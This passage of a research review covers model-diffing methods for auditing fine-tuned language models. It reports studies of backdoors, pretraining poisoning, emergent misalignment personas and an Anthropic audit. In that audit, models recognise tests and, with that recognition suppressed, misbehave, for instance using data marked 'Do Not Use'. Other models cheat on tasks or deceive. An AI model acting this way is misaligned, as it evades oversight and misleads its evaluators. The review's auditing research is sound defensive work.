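Ordinary chat tuning is a more realistic test. Minder and colleagues compared the pretrained and chat versions of three models and found little or nothing. The only clear exception was one position in one model, where the relevant tokens were seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", with no obvious connection to chat. Dumas and colleagues found with their difference SAE that chat tuning does change a model, but it doesn't seem to add one constant, readable shift.

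They also examined three models that other researchers had adapted to interpret biomedical, food or satellite images. The traces in these models were faint, but an agent with the lens and no prompts still did better than one with 50 prompts and no lens. Allowing the agent with the lens five prompts made it do worse. It often got the right idea from the lens and then lost track of it while questioning the models.

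Minder and colleagues concluded that narrow fine-tuning makes model organisms artificially easy to read, and they advised mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when building them. Their warning also applies to other methods. Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on the same kinds of organism, so its success is little evidence that it would work on changes from broader training.

### Counting the words that fine-tuning favours

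A weak trace might still be detectable in the logits. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the logits that the fine-tuned and base models give each token v after the same text x:

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_ft(x) − ℓᵛ_base(x)

At each position t in each passage n, they list the K tokens whose logits have risen most. Each token's score is the number of lists it appears on:

s(v) = Σₙ Σₜ 1[v is among the K largest rises at position t of passage n]

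The highest-scoring tokens are the result. The researchers recommend K = 100 and the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 passages, which gives 30,000 lists.

Here is an invented example with a vocabulary of four words, three passages, one position in each and K = 2.

| Word | Rise in passage 1 | Rise in passage 2 | Rise in passage 3 | Average rise | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3 |
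| oven | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| noon | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| door | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0 |

"Noon" has the highest average because of one large jump in passage 3, perhaps after a phrase about train times. Counting puts "cake" first because it rises in every passage. Adding the same number to every logit changes the size of each rise but not the probabilities, so the size means little by itself. It also leaves the ranking within a passage unchanged, so the count stays the same.

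The method can detect changes that nobody would see in the model's answers. If an unlikely token's logit rises by 2 and the others hardly change, the token becomes about e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. A token with a probability of one in a million would rise to about seven in a million, and a reader would still almost never see it.

On the cake model, the most frequent token was "Technique", which appeared on 20% of the lists. If the lists were random, a given token would appear on at most 0.1% of them, since vocabularies usually have 100,000 tokens or more. "Frozen" was also near the top, and one of the model's false tips is to use frozen butter. On a model hiding the word "smile", the top tokens included "selfies" and "photographers". The results also contain a lot of rubbish, such as strings of zeros and stray punctuation.

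Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on cake models whose training included from zero to two times as much ordinary text as false documents. It found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio, and the auditing agent received higher grades when using it. The improvement on models trained with ordinary text mixed in is important because the lens had failed on them.

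The comparison slightly favors Diff Mining, though, because it used the logit-lens version of the older method, and Minder and colleagues had found that Patchscope gave better results. They also found that the tokens became more relevant towards the last layer, so some of the gain may come simply from reading the end of the network instead of the middle. Every model in the comparison was a version of one small Qwen model with false beliefs about cake.

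A harder test used a Llama model with 70 billion weights from an auditing game, in which teams compete to discover what is wrong with a model. Its makers had taught it 52 false claims about the preferences of reward models, which are networks that score another model's answers during training. They then trained it to hide these biases. In the original game, some teams failed to discover what was wrong with the model even after tens of hours of work.

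One pass of Diff Mining over ordinary web text found tokens related to about a third of the 52 biases. "Chocolate" matched a bias towards putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, and "Kotlin" matched one about Kotlin code. "AI" was on about 60% of the lists, which pointed to the common theme.

This would give an auditor a good start, but the match is easier to see when one already knows the answers. "Chocolate" suggests a topic but not what the model does with it. Some matches are also loose. Kocher and colleagues count "Tech" as evidence that the model habitually urges users to keep up with technology, but such a general word could turn up for other reasons.

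The choice of text also affects the result. When the researchers used multilingual text, "color" came first, which matched a bias towards naming colours in Spanish answers. With school mathematics problems, "odds" appeared near the top, which matched a bias towards writing probabilities as odds. An auditor who used only English web pages would have missed both biases.

The list is sometimes misleading. Mixing ordinary text into the cake training often raised the logits of pornographic words. Kocher and colleagues suggest that web text contains such language and that earlier training had suppressed it. A reviewer unaware of this might conclude that someone had fine-tuned the model on pornography.

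The method has also produced readable results on a model that wasn't built as a test. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a Llama model that learned to reason by training on another model's reasoning, and the method's top tokens for it were "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". So broader fine-tuning can leave a readable trace, although anyone who reads this model's answers can see the same pattern.

### Backdoors and a harmless control

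A backdoor should be difficult for both methods, because ordinary text doesn't contain its trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model to have several backdoors. The triggers ranged from a rare string to the topic of the prompt. The planted behaviours included a fixed reply, a topic worked into normal answers, and compliance with harmful requests.

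On these models, Diff Mining did as well as any other method tested. Training had evidently made the backdoor's words slightly more likely even without the trigger. Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens both depend on such traces, but an attacker can train a backdoor to leave almost none on ordinary text.

The researchers scored each method by how high it ranked a word they knew belonged to the backdoor. They describe this score as only a way to compare methods, since a real auditor wouldn't know the word.

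They also tried to improve the lens by replacing the crude shortcut of the logit lens. Their version first multiplies the difference by a matrix J, which estimates how a small change at the middle layer usually affects the last one:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(J δ̄))

With activation differences, the backdoor's word moved up the ranking for the fixed reply and the topic, but not for compliance with harmful requests.

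The controls may be the most useful part of the study. For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent detections were false. In one, refusal words had stood out in a backdoored model. In the other, a method that searches the weights for likely triggers had ranked the true trigger near the top, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the harmless control. The method had detected that the model was trained on those prompts, not that it had a backdoor.

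A base model, like a single clean chip, doesn't show how much harmless variation to expect. An auditor who compares a suspect model only with its base can see what fine-tuning changed, but not which of those changes harmless fine-tuning would also have caused. These controls help identify such changes, but building one requires the training prompts, which an outside auditor usually doesn't have.

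### Asking a language model to compare answers

A company that offers its model only as an online service may return just text, without activations or a full set of logits. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests what an auditor can learn from the text alone.

The researchers gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed the differences between the two answers. Software grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarised each group as one hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". They dropped a group unless the same model showed the trait in at least 65% of its differences.

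They compared this with a method that uses a sparse autoencoder. The method passes both models' answers through a separate Llama model and looks for features that are active in many more of one model's answers than the other's. The activations it uses come from the Llama model, so this method also depends entirely on the text of the two models' answers.

A language model then judged every hypothesis h on answers to 500 new prompts. Its verdict J was 1 if the behaviour was stronger in the model that h named, −1 if it was stronger in the other model, and 0 if it did not apply. From these verdicts the researchers computed two numbers:

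frequency = (number of prompts with J ≠ 0) / 500

accuracy = (number with J = 1) / (number with J ≠ 0)

Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into one score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which can give very different behaviours the same value. A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases and always identifies the right model scores 0.1. So does one that appears in every case and identifies the right model 55% of the time. A safety reviewer would probably care much more about the first.

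The language model and sparse autoencoder methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall. Both found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. The language model's hypothesis stated this directly and was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%). The language model method also found that the average answer had shortened from 496 tokens to 68, which the sparse autoencoder method missed.

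The sparse autoencoder method tended to describe smaller details. When Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model identified more tables in the newer one's answers, while the sparse autoencoder method identified more vertical bars and hyphens. Both descriptions were right, and the researchers counted tables in 13.9% of the newer model's answers, compared with 0.7% of the older model's.

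The comparison of Gemini releases is valuable because nobody had planted the differences. Both methods averaged above 87% accuracy on the models with planted behaviour, but on the Gemini releases accuracy fell to 63% for the language model and 72% for the sparse autoencoder method. The hypotheses were mostly about formatting and style. The experiment can't show whether that was all that had changed or whether the methods missed something more important.

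Kempf and colleagues tested both methods on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method detected this assumption, though both picked up real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive answers.

The researchers confirmed that the assumption was there by asking questions such as what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed suitable for revealing it. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each of these prompts from each model. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, and the fine-tuned model's answers did so no more often than the base model's. A larger search found 513 suitable prompts among nearly 20,000, but these showed no difference between the models either.

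The judge was also unreliable. Two answers advised modest dress in Morocco, "especially for women", but the judge counted one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. Because the behaviour was so rare, such mistakes could easily hide a small difference.

Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's activations might have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this. They also suggest choosing prompts to bring out a particular behaviour, which could work well for an auditor who already suspects what it is.

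## Does a base model play the part of a golden chip?

Most of the comparisons in the last two sections use the base model as the reference. The base model is convenient because it has the same architecture as the suspect and an auditor can often download it. A golden chip is much harder to obtain, but it has four advantages as a reference. The tester has independent grounds for trusting it, because engineers have taken apart chips from the same batch. It has the same intended function as the suspect, since both come from one layout. Other clean chips show how much harmless variation to expect. The design specifies every gate, so an inspector knows that any different gate is a fault.

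A base model meets each of these conditions only partly, if at all.

### Grounds for trusting the reference

A company that releases a model's weights can publish a checksum, a short code computed from the file. Anyone who downloads the weights can recompute the checksum to confirm that their copy matches the company's. Similarly, an unbroken seal on a box of chips shows that the contents are what the factory shipped. Neither check shows whether a trojan was added before the model was released or the chips were shipped.

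Trusting the model's behaviour requires examining the base model itself, and that work has large gaps. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, note that researchers have barely studied how base models represent personas, the characters, some of them malicious, that a model can imitate.

Model diffing lets an auditor avoid analysing a whole network, but certifying the base model would require that analysis. The effort might be worthwhile, as with taking apart a few chips from a batch, because one audit could serve every model fine-tuned from the same base. However, the auditor has no equivalent of the layout that chip inspectors check against.

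### The same intended function

Two chips made from the same layout are meant to match, but developers fine-tune a model to change its behavior. Many of the differences an auditor finds between a fine-tuned model and its base will therefore be intentional.

But post-training should leave some things unchanged, and a base model is a reasonable reference for those. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, located where Llama 3.1 8B stores facts. They ran the model on a false statement, replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from a true statement, and recorded which replacements moved the answer towards "true". The maps for the base and chat versions had correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. The direction that represents whether a statement is true was also very similar in the two versions. The direction that controls refusals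 differed, which is unsurprising because developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests.

An auditor could therefore treat a large change in stored facts as suspicious, but a large change in refusals might only mean that the training worked.

### The range of harmless variation

The equivalent of a batch of clean chips would be many harmless fine-tunes of the same base model, but researchers have not agreed on a set of these or on what kinds of fine-tuning it should include.

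Researchers can at least train one harmless model for comparison, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did in their backdoor tests. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did this for models that misbehave broadly after training on bad advice. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and another on good answers from the same field. They compared the two copies with each other instead of with the original. Changes caused by training on medical text, for example, should appear in both copies and cancel out in the comparison.

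This control helped, but it didn't remove every harmless difference. When Vetter and colleagues sorted the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most, the majority had no apparent connection with harmful behaviour. Many concerned the structure of a conversation or responded to particular tokens. The researchers also used a single random seed throughout, so the experiment can't show how much two harmless fine-tunes on the same data would differ.

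### A specification for learned behaviour

A trained network has no layout file to check it against. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

Developers write documents that describe how a model should behave, much like a chip's specification, but these documents don't list which features the network should contain or how active each should be on a given text. If a comparison shows that a feature for sarcasm has become more active after fine-tuning, that might be a fault, a side effect of a friendlier tone, or what the developer wanted, and researchers can't tell which from the feature alone.

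Auditors therefore have to define a fault themselves. Vetter and colleagues had a language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. This rule is sensible, but the researchers chose it themselves. It also applies to answers, so it can be used to classify a feature only after someone has shown that the feature affects what the model writes.

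### What subtraction removes

Let C be the sound part of a base model and h a fault that it already has. Fine-tuning adds harmless changes f and a new fault t. Then

reference = C + h

suspect = C + h + f + t

suspect − reference = f + t

The auditor can see both t and f but still has to separate them. The inherited fault h is in both models, so it cancels, and a more sensitive instrument would not recover it. A harmless fine-tune like the one Vetter and colleagues trained is a better reference for isolating t. It is roughly C + h + f, so subtracting it leaves only t, but h still cancels.

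This is a simplification. Networks are not sums of separate parts, and fine-tuning can alter how the model uses a mechanism it already has. If fine-tuning multiplies the strength of h by α, the difference becomes

f + t + (α − 1)h

and h disappears completely only when α = 1. If α is greater than 1, the auditor sees an old fault getting stronger. If α is between 0 and 1, the auditor sees it getting weaker and may not realise that some of it is left.

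*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) contains a measured example of a fault that fine-tuning weakened. The researchers added biased public comments to the pretraining data of small models, so that each model would favour one of two options. They also trained clean models of the same size. These are the results for models with 65 million weights when the biased comments made up 0.1% of the training tokens:

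| Stage | Clean model prefers the favoured option | Biased model prefers it | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55.3% | 73.9% | +18.6 points |
| Fine-tuned | 56.5% | 63.9% | +7.4 points |

An auditor who has only the biased base and its fine-tuned version would see the preference fall by 10 points and might well conclude, correctly, that fine-tuning had made the model fairer. But the auditor could not tell that about 40% of the planted bias remained. The researchers could measure this because they had trained a clean model, which an outside auditor would not have.

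### Personas that were there before fine-tuning

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. To find out what had changed inside the model, they took a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and computed the change in each feature's average activation:

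Δᵢ = average fᵢ (fine-tuned) − average fᵢ (original)

The researchers picked 1,000 of the features that rose most and steered the original model with each one. Ten of these controlled misalignment especially strongly. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the toxic persona. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

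Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including nasty ones. Nasty characters are more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening such a persona easily reduces the model's loss on bad-advice data. It also strengthens the character's other habits. In the symbols above, the persona is h and fine-tuning has raised α. The comparison worked because the model's use of the persona had changed, and it would have missed a persona that was equally active before and after fine-tuning.

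The sparse autoencoder learned its dictionary before the harmful fine-tuning, so the method could only describe the change in terms of old features. The steering results are better evidence that the mechanism existed before the fine-tuning, since they show that the original model's later layers already turned this direction into malicious text. But the original model was the finished GPT-4o, not its pretrained base, so the experiment did not test whether the persona came from pretraining, although that is a plausible inference.

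*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the role of existing personas more directly in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Nadaf used the differences in activations to find a small set of persona directions. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

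The removal result is less decisive than it looks, because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour from the bad advice it was trained on, so it had nothing to generalise. Nadaf also started from a model that had already been instruction-trained, so this experiment doesn't settle where the personas came from either.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues supply some of the missing evidence. They looked for directions for four personas, including an evil one, in OLMo-3 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They could extract working directions after 0.22% of pretraining, and these early directions still steered the finished chat model. The pattern was similar in a second model, Apertus-8B. This makes a pretraining origin much more likely, although the researchers did not test emergent misalignment itself.

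Vetter and colleagues repeated the OpenAI analysis on four open models from three families. Fine-tuning on harmful advice again strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and "jailbreak" characters, which users invoke to get round a model's safety training. It weakened features for refusal and for the assistant's own identity. Steering one Gemma model with a single feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning never produced more than 35%. About a fifth of the features they selected for steering could cause misalignment, but a feature's rank by size of change did not predict how effectively it did so. An auditor who examined only the features that changed most could therefore miss some that are more effective at causing misalignment.

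Because the models' own training data is secret, they also searched an open collection of a million web documents for the text that most activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. Villains in the pretraining text may explain where a persona comes from, but the form of the fine-tuning data evidently affects whether it dominates the model's behavior.

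*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a competing account of fine-tuning. It argues that harmful training may damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct, as well as shifting the assistant towards a bad one. To separate the two effects, it proposes training a model on harmful data while forcing it to preserve how it answers questionnaires in character. If damage accounts for much of the effect, more of the change is new rather than inherited from the base model.

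Wang and colleagues also found an inherited fault that nobody had planted. Their starting point, a version of GPT-4o without safety training, sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users without being asked. Fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made this worse. An auditor who looked only at what changed during fine-tuning would probably have blamed the harmless text, even though the fault was already in the reference model.

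### Refusals before safety training

Many researchers assumed that models learn to refuse harmful requests only during fine-tuning. Refusal is a good test of whether a behaviour that looks new after fine-tuning was absent from the base model, although it is a behaviour developers want rather than a fault.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of them and the chat models 90%. In two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, a single direction controlled refusal. Removing it almost eliminated refusals, and a direction taken from the chat model worked in the base model too. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) had also found that the chat models' refusal direction responds to requests in much the same way in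 base models, and suggests that safety training repurposes this direction instead of creating it.

Kissane and colleagues wondered whether the base models refused only because their training data included ChatGPT's refusals from the web, so they also tested LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and steering often made it say it didn't understand or couldn't help. Removing the refusal direction did not stop it from refusing, so fine-tuning may have added a different mechanism in this model.

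Readers of the post also suggested that some of these models were not base models in the usual sense. The developers of Qwen2, the next version of Qwen, say they included instruction examples and text generated by earlier Qwen models in its pretraining data. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Kissane and colleagues accepted this as a limitation. It is also a problem for anyone who uses such a model as a reference, because developers decide which models to call "base", and a base model's training may already include much of what the auditor expects to find only in the fine-tuned version.

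Du and colleagues later found that the chat model's refusal direction works in the base model, but that the base model's direction has only a limited effect in the chat model. This fits the earlier results reasonably well. Fine-tuning seems to build on a mechanism the base model already has and add to it, so the difference an auditor sees is a mixture of f and (α − 1)h.

### Faults planted in pretraining

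A base model learns personas and refusals from ordinary text. An attacker can also plant a fault in it by publishing web documents that a developer will collect for pretraining.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant as models grow, even though those documents make up a smaller share of the data. The team pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, adding documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, including the largest, where they made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

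A backdoor that produces gibberish is a nuisance rather than a danger, and the researchers did not test whether this one would survive the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages.

Later studies differ on how much planted behaviour survives fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that behaviour planted in pretraining can survive clean fine-tuning, and may barely show until afterwards. In the propaganda study, larger models lost more of the planted bias, with fine-tuning leaving about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights. One possible reason is that a general bias affects many ordinary answers, so ordinary training can correct it,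 whereas clean data never contains a backdoor's trigger and so gives the model no reason to change how it responds to that trigger.

A backdoor that stays hidden until fine-tuning would mislead an auditor comparing the base and fine-tuned models. Neither model would show any sign of it without the trigger. If the auditor did use the trigger, only the fine-tuned model would misbehave, and the auditor would probably suspect the fine-tuning data, even though that data was clean.

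A poisoned base model is like a golden design that already contains a trojan, because every model fine-tuned from it could carry the backdoor. Comparing several companies' versions of the same base would therefore not help much in detecting it.

### The case for comparing anyway

The base model is still a useful reference, because many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers appear or grow during fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues give the examples of sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, and reward hacking, where it exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Minder and colleagues add that rewarding a model for success on long tasks could teach it to deceive. An auditor looking for such changes has good reason to start with fine-tuning.

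The comparison also makes the search much smaller. Wang and colleagues narrowed 2.1 million features to 1,000 candidates, then to ten. In the four models Vetter and colleagues studied, between 7% and 27% of features showed any change in average activation on the test prompts. Reading all the features of a large model is infeasible at present, but checking a thousand with the help of steering is practical.

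A comparison can also detect that a model is using an old mechanism in a new way before its answers reveal it. When Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers into otherwise correct training data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active once 5% of the data was wrong. The model's answers still scored zero for misalignment at that point, and rose above zero only when wrong answers reached 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero on the same test but had become more deceptive in other ways.

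Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was easy. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, they had prompts that brought it out, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. When they repeated the ranking without those prompts, using only the fine-tuning data, four persona features were still among the top 100. But to confirm that these features mattered, they had to steer the model and grade the result for a kind of misbehaviour they had already defined. The effects of broader training may also be harder to interpret, as the weak traces of chat tuning in the previous section suggest.

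### What a clean comparison supports

Suppose an auditor compares a fine-tuned model with its base and finds nothing alarming. How much this supports depends on what else the auditor knows:

| Claim | What the auditor needs besides the clean comparison |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning caused no fault of a certain kind and size on the text tested | Evidence that the method detects planted faults of that kind and size |
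| Fine-tuning caused no fault at all | Test text that includes any trigger, and a method sensitive to every kind of fault |
| The fine-tuned model is no more dangerous than its base | All of the above, and evidence that new abilities have not made an old fault more harmful |
| The fine-tuned model is safe | All of the above, and independent evidence that the base is safe |

An auditor can realistically support the claim in the top row. The claim about danger needs extra evidence because a fault can stay the same while its consequences get worse. A base model that tends to write destructive commands does little harm if it only completes text. The same tendency matters far more once fine-tuning has taught the model to run commands on a user's computer, even though h has not changed and would not appear in the comparison.

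For some decisions, it is enough to know how a model has changed. A company that has used a model for a year and wants to install a fine-tuned version mainly needs to know whether the new version is worse. Its year of use provides some independent evidence about the old version, though only for the situations that came up. A company choosing its first model has no such record, so even if a comparison finds no worrying differences between a fine-tuned model and an unexamined base, the company has very little reason to trust either.

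## What does comparing one checkpoint with another add?

A comparison between a base model and the finished product gives only the total of everything that training changed. If the developer saved checkpoints c₀, c₁, …, cₙ along the way, they can split that total into steps:

cₙ − c₀ = (c₁ − c₀) + (c₂ − c₁) + … + (cₙ − cₙ₋₁)

This holds for the weights and for the activations or logits on a fixed text. Each step covers a known stretch of training, so once the developer finds the step in which a behaviour appeared, they can examine the data and rewards used in that stretch.

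Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated the model's activations into sentences, which suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They found the cause by reading activations, not by subtracting one checkpoint from another, but the case shows that a developer can trace a fault that appears partway through training back to the training data.

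### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a pre-release safety audit that included a comparison of two checkpoints. The final model was the one being tested, and the reference was an early checkpoint from post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained base model into an assistant.

The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a post-training checkpoint and confirmed that it worked about equally well on other checkpoints. They could then use the same features for both models and compare each feature's average activation per token. Unlike stage-wise diffing, which retrains the feature dictionary for each model, this method kept the dictionary fixed, so a concept missing from it could not appear in the results.

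They used eight sets of text. Four contained staged opportunities for misconduct: synthetic honeypots (invented situations that tempt a model working as an agent to do something wrong) and tests for blackmail, research sabotage and financial crime. Two more asked for the model's opinions and tested for sycophancy. The last two, pretraining documents and ordinary chat questions, served mainly as controls.

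On the misconduct tests, several of the features whose activation increased most responded to fake, fictional or machine-generated text. Another responded to discussions of AI safety and the rationalist movement, an online community that often writes about AI safety. The table ranks the features by this increase, with a dash where a feature was outside the top ten.

| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crime |
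|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Fictional content | – | 7 | – | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |

Anthropic interprets this as growing evaluation awareness, meaning that the model increasingly represents tests as tests. The honeypot result is the easiest to interpret because the researchers measured activations only on the prompts. On the other three tests they included the model's answers, so a feature could have risen just because the model had written that the scenario looked fake. Features hardly changed on the pretraining documents but changed a lot on the chat questions, though mostly in ways related to chat formatting.

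The rankings still needed a lot of interpretation, because they also included features for C# code, word fragments and colons in data files. A feature for sexual role-play was in the top ten on three of the four misconduct tests. The features that fell most included one for mystical, often harmful AI characters and one for jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs, which suggests a real improvement. No feature for deception or secrecy stood out, though Anthropic warns that this doesn't rule out deception.

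Because the comparison uses only two checkpoints, it shows only that the change happened somewhere between early and late post-training. Anthropic suspects that the model could already recognise tests near the start and that training made this recognition more prominent. In the symbols of the previous section, this would mean that an existing h grew stronger because α rose above 1. The honeypots closely resemble scenarios that Anthropic used in training, so training on those scenarios is a plausible cause. To test that, the researchers would need checkpoints from just before and just after the model trained on them.

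### Amplifying the difference between two models

Anthropic also compared outputs, using a technique called logit diff amplification that Aranguri and McGrath of the company Goodfire had described. It generates text from modified logits:

ℓ_amplified = ℓ_final + γ(ℓ_final − ℓ_earlier)

With γ = 0 this is the final model, and with γ = −1 it is the earlier one. With γ = 1, the amplified model is twice as far from the earlier model as the final one is. In terms of probabilities,

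p_amplified ∝ p_final × (p_final / p_earlier)^γ

Suppose training raised the probability of a token from 0.1% to 1% and lowered all the others in proportion. With γ = 1, the token gets a weight of 1% × 10 = 10%, or about 9% after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. A tester would see it about once in eleven samples instead of once in a hundred.

On the honeypots, the final Sonnet 4.5 model already described the situation as a test more often than earlier checkpoints or the previous release, Claude Sonnet 4. Amplification raised the rate further, and the amplified model often mentioned the test sooner. In one scenario, where the model could alter files in its own interest, the unamplified model treated the situation as real, while the amplified model wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it.

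But Anthropic's graph and examples of this effect compare Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4. They show a difference between the two releases but don't show at which stage of training the change happened.

Amplification also made the model blunter, relative to both Sonnet 4 and the earlier checkpoint. When correcting a user's mistake, it sometimes began by offering a "reality check". Anthropic attributes this to training against sycophancy and suggests that too much of this training could make a model rude. Amplification therefore gave an early view of what might happen if the trend continued.

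The method magnifies chance changes as well as trends. A token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million would get a weight of one in a thousand, even if the rise meant nothing. Odd behaviour in the amplified model is therefore a reason to look for the same behaviour in the real one.

### Suppressing the features

The diff had shown that certain features were more active on tests, but not that they affected the model's behaviour. If they did, the model might behave well partly because it recognises tests, and its test results would overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

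Anthropic tried suppressing 14 directions by steering against them at every token. Four were the features in the table above. Six were other features, which the researchers had found by different means, such as checking what was active when the model mentioned being tested. The last four came from pairs of prompts, one describing a real scenario and one a fictional scenario, for example. These are the results on 100 honeypot prompts:

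| Model | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered along random features | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, with a test-related direction suppressed | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sonnet 4 | About 11% |

Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 described the situation as a test more than 80% of the time. Suppressing any of the 14 directions lowered this rate, but doing so led to misconduct for only some of them.

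The random features are an important control, because any strong enough disturbance might have made the model misbehave. Steering with ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones did not cause misbehavior. The control is less exact for the four directions from prompt pairs, because their strengths varied. The 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, and most of the others were between 0% and 5%. With 100 prompts, the difference between 9% and 11% is too small to show that Sonnet 4.5 was still better than Sonnet 4 in the worst case.

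The effect also depended on the test. On 50 research sabotage prompts, suppression raised misconduct from zero to a few percent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. On the financial crime test, misconduct stayed at zero.

In another experiment, an auditing model held longer conversations with Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of concerning behaviour more than suppressing random features did. In one conversation, the unsteered model refused to train on user data marked "Do Not Use". With the feature suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. The feature was one of the four the diff had identified, so this experiment is the best evidence that the diff had found something important.

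Anthropic then repeated the suppression on an earlier checkpoint. Misconduct rose more than it had in the final model, and on the honeypots it sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's rate. The final model had therefore improved in ways that did not depend on recognising tests. Anthropic could not have established this from the diff or from an intervention on the final model alone.

It is still uncertain how much the growth of these features contributed to the model's good behaviour. The researchers had the earlier checkpoint answer each honeypot prompt ten times. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the features' natural activation predicted misconduct only weakly. A suppressed direction might also carry some information about ethics, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely but can't exclude.

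### Later audits at Anthropic

In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an earlier checkpoint, the pretrained base model, as the reference for the post-trained model. Researchers collected transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved, cut each one just before the bad action, and had both models continue it. The post-trained model cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often than the base model, but deceived and acted destructively modestly less often.

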